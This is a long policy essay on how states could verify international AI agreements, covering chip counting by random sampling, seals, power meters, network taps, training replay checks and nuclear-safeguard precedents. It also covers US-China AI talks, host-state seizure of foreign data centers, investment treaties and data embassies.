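Inspectors can often detect missing chips by checking a small random sample of those a state has declared. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips and 1 percent of them, or 1,000, are missing. Each random check has a 99 percent chance of finding the chip present. The chance that 300 checks all find the chip present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing.

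The number of checks depends mainly on the share that is missing. If 1 percent of a million chips were missing, 300 checks would still be enough. Smaller gaps take far more work to find:

| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 100 | About 3,000 |
| 8 (one server) | About 31,000 |

Whether 300 checks are enough depends on the rule being verified. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, 1,000 missing chips would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in California's SB 53. A state could not secretly train a very large model on those chips in a reasonable time, but it could easily run a stolen one.

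The inspectors must choose the chips unpredictably, and the state must not be able to fill gaps by moving chips between sites. The inspectors could ask the state to stop moving chips during the check, then visit several sites at once. They also need to allow for repairs. If 1 percent of chips are away at a workshop, inspectors who check 300 chips will find about three missing even in an honest country.

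These checks cannot detect undeclared chips, because the inspectors draw their sample from the declaration. A state that declared 100,000 chips and hid another 100,000 would pass all 300 checks, and would still pass if the inspectors examined every chip on the list.

Inspectors have to look for hidden chips by other means. At about 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, 100,000 accelerators draw 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or from anyone with power grid data. A thousand accelerators draw only 1.5 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images a useful supplement but not robust enough to be a main method.

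### Seals, cameras and power meters

A seal on a server rack shows whether someone has opened it since the inspectors' last visit. Cameras at the doors record what goes in and out without filming the screens inside. Repairs make both harder to use. If 5 percent of 100,000 accelerators failed each year, technicians would replace about 14 a day, breaking seals every day. Inspectors would need to stay on site or review recordings of each repair.

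They may also have to check whether the owner has modified the chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this is easy if the chips were built to show signs of tampering. The paper also proposes comparing a data center's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips. But if that estimate could be wrong by 5 percent, a site with 100,000 declared chips could hide about 5,000 more. The meters must also cover every power source, including generators.

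### Finding out what chips are doing

Counting chips doesn't show whether a data center is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. Signed attestations from the chips could help inspectors tell the difference. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could also store traces of their work for confidential analysis, which would give inspectors more information than any other method. But each state would have to trust chips from the other's suppliers. China has already accused Nvidia of building back doors into its products, and American officials would probably be just as suspicious of Huawei's.

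The TEE.fail attack is another reason for doubt. It lets someone with physical access to a server forge attestations, and a state always has that access in its own data centers. Baker and colleagues warn that states might have to replace insecure chips, which would be expensive and take years.

States could instead add network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and check later whether that data matches the declared work. FlexHEG, the sealed guarantee processor, is a stronger version of this idea. Operators could fit some taps to existing chips, so the two states would not need to trust the chip maker, but both would have to examine the taps. Baker and colleagues list designing the taps and analyzing the data as unsolved problems.

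Inspectors can also repeat part of the work to see whether they get the same result:

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the unfinished model every hour. It gives the inspectors a hash of each copy and of the data and code used.
2. After the training run, the inspectors pick some of the hours at random.
3. The developer loads the saved copies, data and code for those hours onto a small cluster of machines that both states have examined and guard together.
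4. The cluster repeats each hour of training and compares the result with the next saved copy, allowing for small rounding differences.
5. Only the verdict, "match" or "no match", leaves the cluster.

A 90-day run lasts 2,160 hours. If inspectors repeated 22 of those hours, about 1 percent of the work, they would have a 90 percent chance of catching a developer that had falsified a tenth of its records. Repeating those 22 hours would take about three months on a cluster with a hundredth as many chips as the original. Inspectors could test a sample of a finished model's answers in much the same way, as in Rinberg and colleagues' method for finding hidden data.

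Work that the developer never declared won't be in the sample, so inspectors have to add up all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. A state can exploit uncertainty here too, by underreporting how efficiently its chips run. If they really reach 40 percent of their theoretical speed in training but the state reports 35 percent, one-eighth of its computing power is free for secret work. At a site with 100,000 chips, that is equivalent to 12,500 chips.

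A dishonest developer might also design data or code that passes the repeat test while concealing the purpose of the training. Baker and colleagues say detecting this is still an open problem. They outline a plausible answer to every obstacle they found, including this one, but expect that cheats will be able to evade chip monitoring until much more research is done. Their paper draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed. A plausible answer is also much weaker evidence than a system that has withstood a serious attempt to cheat it.

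### People who know

Methods that rely on people need little new technology. A state could reward employees of the other state's AI companies for confidentially reporting violations, inspectors could interview them, and intelligence agencies could gather evidence without anyone's permission.

A large violation is harder to keep secret than a small one because more people know about it. If 200 people knew about a hidden data center and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87 percent. With ten people, it would be under 10 percent. These figures are illustrative, and an authoritarian government could make a report less likely by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. If the report comes from a spy, the intelligence agency that receives it often can't show its evidence to other governments without exposing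 the source.

### Why weights are harder to verify than chips

Copying weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors could account for every authorized copy and still not know whether another existed. Searching for a secret copy is impractical because it fits on a portable drive. Inspectors therefore have to monitor the chips that could run the weights.

This can work when a model is used at large scale. A copy that serves 100 million people needs thousands of accelerators, and power meters or network taps might reveal them. But a laboratory that wants a model for one weapons project needs very little hardware. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2 terabytes of memory, enough to run a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. Finding one missing server among 100,000 declared chips would take about 31,000 checks, and those checks would not find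 a server that was never declared.

Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. They think signed reports and network taps might also cover smaller uses. Chips could keep a model's weights encrypted and pass them only to other protected chips, so that every copy and use would be on record. The developer would have to train the model on such chips from the start, since no inspection can prove that nobody has already copied an existing model.

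Some narrower promises are easier to check, such as a developer's promise to use the same model it tested. The developer can register a hash of the weights at the time of the test, and an attested program can compute the hash again when it loads them. A promise to share the country's best model with other states is harder to check, because inspectors would also have to rule out a better one that the developer had kept back.

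States may also want to know whether the other side protects its weights against criminals and terrorists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that it may be easy to confirm that a site can prevent chip theft but difficult to confirm that it can protect weights. Inspectors can see guards and fences, but a single hidden software flaw may be enough for someone to steal the weights. An inspector who studied the software closely enough to find such flaws would also learn how to break in.

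### What inspectors could take home

Governments have rejected inspection methods that leaked important secrets, and a data center contains secrets worth billions of dollars. To protect them, inspectors could leave all their electronic equipment inside the building and take out only a short result that both sides have read.

The two sides must then trust the equipment. The host may suspect that the inspectors' devices are bugged, while the inspectors may suspect that the host's devices give false readings. One answer is for the inspectors to bring 20 identical devices and let the host take apart ten of its choice. If five of the 20 contained bugs, the host would have only about a 2 percent chance of picking none of them, although it would still have to recognize a bug when it saw one. Checking the devices also doesn't prevent inspectors from remembering sensitive details, such as how a developer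 has arranged its machines.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material. Inspectors then audit the records, measure samples, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. Baker and colleagues based their list of goals on an IAEA framework.

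Much of the nuclear safeguards system carries over to chips. Both nuclear safeguards and chip verification depend on a scarce industrial product that states can count, and random sampling works equally well for both. The IAEA also reports apparent violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, instead of punishing them itself. States could separate checking from punishment in the same way for AI, and could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of cheating.

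Iraq showed that checking only declared material isn't enough. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret nuclear weapons program, parts of it at Tuwaitha, a complex that the IAEA had been inspecting regularly. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which requires more information from states and gives inspectors access to more places. A system for chips that covered only declared data centers would have the same gap that inspections in Iraq had.

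The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails in other ways. Unlike plutonium, weights can be copied over a network. Nuclear work also leaves particles that inspectors can find years later by wiping surfaces with a cloth, but chips leave no such trace in a room. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount hardly changes, whereas the dangerous number of chips keeps shrinking as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a limit of 8,000 chips would have to fall to 1,000 after two years to have the same effect.

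The most important difference is that the two countries whose compliance would matter most in AI, the United States and China, are recognized nuclear-weapon states, so the IAEA inspects only facilities they volunteer. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, is a better precedent in this respect. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year and gave each missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* likewise describes a treaty with a few highly structured inspections to count specific hardware as a precedent for data centers. But New START expired in February 2026, and it covered hundreds of missiles and bombers, whereas an AI agreement would have to cover millions of chips.

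### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington on September 25, the two governments announced that the dialogue would continue. They promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to both governments' texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

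The public agenda for talks between the US and China does not include verification. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the American side expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and keeping humans in control, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Talks about testing could still be useful later, because neither state can verify the other's tests until they agree on what to measure.

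The incident channel needs no inspections, because each government decides what to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Those reporting systems could later supply some of the information for declarations. In the nuclear precedent, however, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to let inspectors into each other's missile bases until 1987.

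Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The methods for monitoring chips wouldn't help much, because they can't show whether an officer thought about a decision or simply approved a machine's recommendation.

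Politics may rule out anything more ambitious for now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the current relationship allows. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was set for November 27, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

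## When the host state stops cooperating

Inspectors, the engineers who run a data center and the trucks that bring spare parts can enter only while the host government lets them in. A developer that puts weights or chips abroad needs that government's cooperation for as long as they stay there, and the developer's bargaining position weakens once the data center is built. Quinn Emanuel points out that a software company can move its staff or its computing work, whereas a campus worth billions of dollars stays tied to one power grid, one water system and one set of permits.

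### Legal demands, permits and power

The mildest step is a legal demand for access. Governments may have the power to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that even close allies' laws don't always match American interests. A local subsidiary can't hand over readable weights if only people abroad hold the key, but the host may not accept that explanation. In 2016 Brazilian police jailed a Facebook vice-president overnight because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not supplied messages it said it did not have.

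A host that wants to avoid an open dispute can delay an expansion permit, a grid connection or a customs form. If 5 percent of a site's 100,000 accelerators fail each year, a six-month customs delay on spare parts leaves it about 2,500 chips short, or 2.5 percent of its capacity. Cutting off grid power is much more drastic, because the site stops as soon as its generators run out of fuel.

In the Gulf, the state may also be a business partner. *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (Hajjaji, 2025) explains that state investors may want a veto over key operating decisions, and that most data centers there stand on land the developer has a long-term right to use but doesn't own.

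### Expelling people

A host can cancel the visas of foreign engineers, which leaves the site without the people who would shut it down in an emergency. It can also expel inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002.

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon, and the IAEA monitored them with seals, cameras and resident inspectors. The agreement broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret uranium program and the United States and its partners suspended promised fuel oil shipments. In December, North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. They left on December 31, and ten days later the country announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA reported the matter to the UN Security Council in February 2003. North Korea extracted plutonium from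 about 8,000 spent fuel rods, and the Council imposed broad sanctions only after the country tested its first bomb in October 2006.

The monitoring let everyone know at once what had happened, but it could not make any government act. Governments would have much less time to respond with AI. North Korea took almost four years after expelling inspectors to test a nuclear weapon, while a host that expels inspectors from a working data center can load a different model the same day. An agreement on AI should therefore specify what happens after an expulsion, for example that the key holders stop releasing keys and the license issuer stops renewing the chips' licenses.

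### Taking over the company

A government can also take control of a company without entering its buildings. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used the 1952 Goods Availability Act for the first time. The law let it block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips and was owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The government feared that Nexperia's chief executive, who had founded Wingtech, was moving technology and production to China. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended him and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a temporary manager.

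China had already responded by banning exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages most of the company's chips. Car makers began to run short of chips, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico. The Chinese unit told its staff to ignore instructions from the Dutch head office, which then stopped sending it silicon wafers. The Netherlands suspended its order on November 19, after China started to allow some exports again. The court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into the company.

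The Dutch government gained control of the head office but not of an overseas factory. A host that took over a developer's local subsidiary would have the same problem if the keys, software updates and replacement chips all came from abroad. It would gain more control if the subsidiary could request keys, because the new managers could send a request that looked routine. A developer should therefore give its foreign subsidiaries no authority over keys.

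### Soldiers in the data center

Armed seizure is the most extreme step. Suppose an American developer owns a foreign data center with 100,000 accelerators. The weights on its drives are encrypted, and the keys are on a server in another country. Each chip has a 30-day license, which the developer last renewed five days ago. The servers are running the model, so they hold decrypted weights in protected memory.

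| Time | In the building | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Troops disarm the guards at the gate, and someone raises the alarm | The security team stops key releases and license renewals, and orders the servers to shut down |
| 02:03 | Technicians cut the power to the server hall, and the decrypted weights fade from memory | The team checks which servers have stopped |
| 02:10 | Troops reach the hall and cut the network line | The team can no longer send commands |
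| 03:00 | The army has the staff, the chips and the encrypted drives | The owner cancels local logins and destroys this site's key |
| 08:00 | The host's engineers restore power, but the servers can't get a key | The chip maker stops sending updates and spare parts |
| 14:00 | The engineers load an open-weight model | The owner can't stop them |
| Day 25 | The licenses run out and the chips halt | The issuer refuses to renew them |

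The host ends up with encrypted files and 25 days of computing. At 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip, that is about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly below the training threshold in California's SB 53. During that time, the host could run an open-weight model for its whole government. To keep using the chips after that, it would have to modify them one by one, so at first it would have enough working chips for a laboratory but not for a national service.

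The first ten minutes matter most for the weights. A developer can't expect technicians to shut down the servers at gunpoint, so the servers should also stop automatically when they lose contact with the owner. If they wait ten minutes before stopping, a ten-minute cable fault will also shut down the service, but waiting a day would give the army a day to work on machines that still hold the weights. Clever attackers would leave the line connected so that everything looked normal, so the alarm must not depend on that line.

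Once the network is cut, the developer can't erase the drives, but destroying the encryption key would make the data on them unreadable. This is only safe if each site has its own key and the developer keeps a copy of the model elsewhere. Destroying the key also helps protect the developer's employees, because an army that held them could no longer obtain the key by threatening them. The army would have to believe the key was gone, so the developer should announce its policy of destroying keys before any crisis.

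The result changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Change | What happens to the weights | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|
| No licenses | No difference | The host can use them until they wear out |
| Staff help the host | Servers may keep running while the host tries to read their memory | 25 days, or longer if staff can trick the issuer into renewing |
| The host owns the chips | The host may have tampered with the servers months earlier | The host already has them, so the owner has nothing to take back |
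| The key is stored on site | The host can attack the device that holds it | No difference |

The "no licenses" row describes today's chips. If 5 percent failed each year and the host could get no replacements, about 86 percent would still work after three years.

The weights are most at risk when the host owns the servers, because a host can secretly tamper with its own servers and take the weights without a raid that would set off an alarm. Requiring several custodians to approve each key release doesn't help if they all believe the server is genuine.

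### When the host can't protect the site

A friendly host may also fail to protect data centers from attack by others. On March 1, 2026, Iran responded to American and Israeli attacks by hitting two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates with drones. Another drone struck near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Latitude Media calls this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that run cloud computing on the largest scale. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and fire suppression systems caused water damage. The attacks affected only three of the Gulf's 233 data centers, but banking, payment and consumer apps across the region went offline.

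Cloud companies normally guard against failures by dividing a region into "availability zones", each with its own data centers. If two zones each had a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, both would fail in only one year in 10,000. In a war, such failures are far from independent. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which made the whole region unavailable. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. In September, according to Reuters, AWS said it could not restore access to the Bahrain region, or to data that customers had kept only in one of its three Emirati zones. Most Bahrain customers had moved their work elsewhere in time,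 after AWS advised them to.

Iran's state media claimed the Bahrain facility was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. An attacker can therefore target a data center because of what its owner does for another government, whatever the host's policy. Brookings adds that no agreement with a host can guarantee the machines' physical safety.

The UAE is revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus and is considering spreading the facilities out and putting some underground, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Dispersal makes a single strike less damaging, but it gives the developer more sites to guard against theft. War can also raise costs. Just Security describes a model in which a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs (excluding computing equipment), and war insurance at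 0.5 percent of the investment per year would probably make a UAE data center less profitable than an American one. That insurance would cost $50 million a year for a $10 billion site.

### What the United States has agreed with Gulf states

The Gulf approvals show who would control the chips in a dispute. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026) describes the first entry below as a preliminary agreement, and the chips did not arrive on nearly that scale.

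| Date and country | Quantity | Recipients | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, UAE | About 500,000 a year | Not settled | Preliminary agreement |
| November 2025, UAE | Up to 35,000 | G42 | Security and reporting requirements |
| November 2025, Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 | Humain, a state-owned company | Security and reporting requirements |
| July 2026, UAE | No stated limit | Government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies | No license needed, but approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 |
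| November 2026, Qatar | 300,000 | Up to 200,000 for American-owned data centers, the rest for the state-owned company QAI | American ownership of up to two-thirds |

The Qatar figures come from Wilkins's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined*. According to Just Security, 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center. At that rate, the Emirati campus would hold about 1.75 million chips when complete.

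G42, the UAE's main AI company, is building the campus, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate its first large cluster, Stargate UAE. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser. A foreign developer running its weights on G42's machines would therefore be in a position close to one where the host state owns the chips. Qatar's terms are safer for American developers in this respect, although the American-owned buildings will still be on Qatari soil and depend on Qatari power.

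Just Security criticizes the July 2026 rule for dropping the security conditions on earlier shipments, including limits on remote use by Chinese companies. The criticism is fair but slightly overstated, because the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), keeps the separate license requirements for forbidden uses and users. The November 2026 rule on remote access, which came after Just Security's article, also restricts large-scale service to Chinese firms.

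The April 2027 deadline gives Washington some leverage over the UAE. If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep their status. But a refusal would affect only future deliveries. It would not stop the chips G42 had already installed, unlike an expiring license built into the chips.

The argument for keeping the most sensitive work at home is strong. Yusuf Mahmood, then a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer before the 2025 deals that weights would be significantly harder to secure abroad, and another researcher noted that American intelligence agencies are less able to investigate theft there. Brookings suggests deciding which assets and kinds of work can go to which countries. Being near users helps with answering their questions but usually not with training, so a developer could train its newest model at home and send abroad only older models,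 whose loss would matter less.

### Suing the host

A developer that loses a data center to its host state may be able to claim compensation under an investment treaty. These treaties let foreign investors bring claims against a state before an international tribunal instead of in the state's courts. Quinn Emanuel says they typically require compensation for expropriation, which can be direct, such as seizing a building, or indirect, such as arbitrarily canceling a permit so that the building becomes worthless. They also require fair treatment and "full protection and security".

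An American developer may have no investment treaty to rely on. The United States has one with Bahrain but not with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. The developer could invest through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host state, as Britain does with the UAE, but it would have to do so before a dispute was foreseeable.

The usual remedy is money, which often takes years to win and longer to collect. Former shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos began proceedings against Russia in 2005, won about $50 billion in 2014, and were still trying to collect it more than a decade later. Money can replace seized chips, since tribunals commonly value property as of the time of the seizure and add interest. It is a poor remedy for stolen weights, because an award can't ensure that the host deletes every copy. A host might also argue that copying weights isn't expropriation, since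 the developer still has the originals.

Many treaties also contain exceptions for essential security interests. In 2011 India canceled a contract that gave the company Devas access to satellite spectrum. A tribunal decided in 2016 that the exception covered the 60 percent of the spectrum that India needed for its armed forces, so India owed compensation only for the other 40 percent. A government that seized an AI data center would almost certainly claim a military need, and that claim would be more plausible for frontier AI than for most other assets.

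A treaty claim over an attack by a third country is harder still, because "full protection and security" normally requires the host state only to take reasonable care. In 1990 a tribunal ordered Sri Lanka to pay $460,000 for a shrimp farm destroyed during an operation against rebels, because the government had not taken reasonable precautions. AWS would need to show a similar failure by Bahrain, and even a careful government can miss some of the drones in a large attack.

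### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center, or part of one, that the host state promises to treat much like a foreign embassy. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first agreement of this kind. Estonia keeps backups of essential records, such as its population and land registers, in a data center owned by Luxembourg's government. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part without permission, and the equipment and data are immune from search and seizure.

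The agreement suits its purpose well. Estonia and Luxembourg are allies in the EU and NATO, and Estonia wants the copies in case it loses its own data centers in an attack. If Luxembourg broke its promise, Estonia would lose secrecy but still have the originals. A developer that relied on one foreign site to serve millions of customers would have much more at stake.

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would extend the idea to companies. It has three types of hub:

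- A private hub is a data center that a foreign government uses for its own data and services, with immunities agreed between the two states.
- An extended hub is one that a company operates under an agreement with a foreign government, whose law applies there.
- A virtual hub is a Saudi provider's service for foreign customers, under the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia has approved.

An American developer would probably need an extended or virtual hub. These could protect its data from Saudi court orders, which are much more likely than a raid. But foreign law would apply to the hub, so American authorities could demand data stored in Saudi Arabia.

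Immunity is a promise not to enter, and it doesn't physically stop anyone. In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran's government endorsed the seizure. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to free the hostages, but they were held for 444 days in all. Immunity also doesn't stop a missile, a remote intrusion or a power failure. It may also hinder arms control, because inspectors checking an AI agreement would need the foreign government's permission to enter.

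### The host's case

The same safeguards can look to the host like foreign control over its infrastructure. A country may provide the land, electricity and much of the money for a data center, then move its hospitals' and ministries' computer systems onto it. If a company abroad holds the keys and the chips need its permission every 30 days, a foreign government can pressure that company to switch off all the chips.

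This has already happened with ordinary software. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off service to Nayara Energy, a partly Russian-owned Indian refiner, after the European Union sanctioned the company. Nayara was operating legally in India. It sued, and Microsoft restored the service within days. Companies and governments outside the United States also lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of a US government order.

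The UAE faces a version of this problem with its chips. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) notes that the Gulf's chips and much of the software on them are American and licensed. American export control experts told EnterpriseAM, in *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), that they had never seen a requirement like the one for G42 to become a "US company" and didn't know whether it meant registering in an American state or selling a majority of the shares. Emirati leaders may have to choose between control of their leading AI company and its access to chips.

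The host's argument is strongest for services its own people depend on, and much weaker for a cluster that trains a foreign company's next model. A developer could therefore keep sole control of its newest weights but place an older model for hospitals under keys that local custodians share, with a guaranteed period of service after any dispute. This would require the host to accept that it can't seize the best model, and the developer to accept that it can't cut off the model hospitals use.

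A host without such assurance has good reason to buy Chinese chips, use open-weight models or look for ways around the locks. Strict controls may therefore make seizure less rewarding but give the host more reason to prepare for it.

### Compulsion by the home state

Moving the keys away from the host state usually leaves them accessible to the developer's home state. That government would not need to raid a data center to get them, because the company's executives, engineers and original copies of the weights are already under its law.

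The United States can pressure AI companies in several ways. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put national defense contracts ahead of other work, though Congress has to renew its main powers periodically. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon instead labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Nobody has tested in court whether the Defense Production Act lets the government demand a model's weights. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even if the servers are abroad. China's National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and they have much less prospect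 of challenging it in court.

American courts can limit emergency powers. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, and the owners got their mills back intact. If a government held a model's weights for two months, a court could order it to return or delete them, but the developer could not be sure that every copy was gone.

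Dividing the key among custodians in several countries does little against the home state if the developer keeps a complete copy at its headquarters, as almost every developer does. The home state could also order the issuer of chip licenses to stop renewing them for a country it wanted to punish. If G42 became an American company, it could probably buy chips more easily, but the United States would then have these powers over G42 as well.
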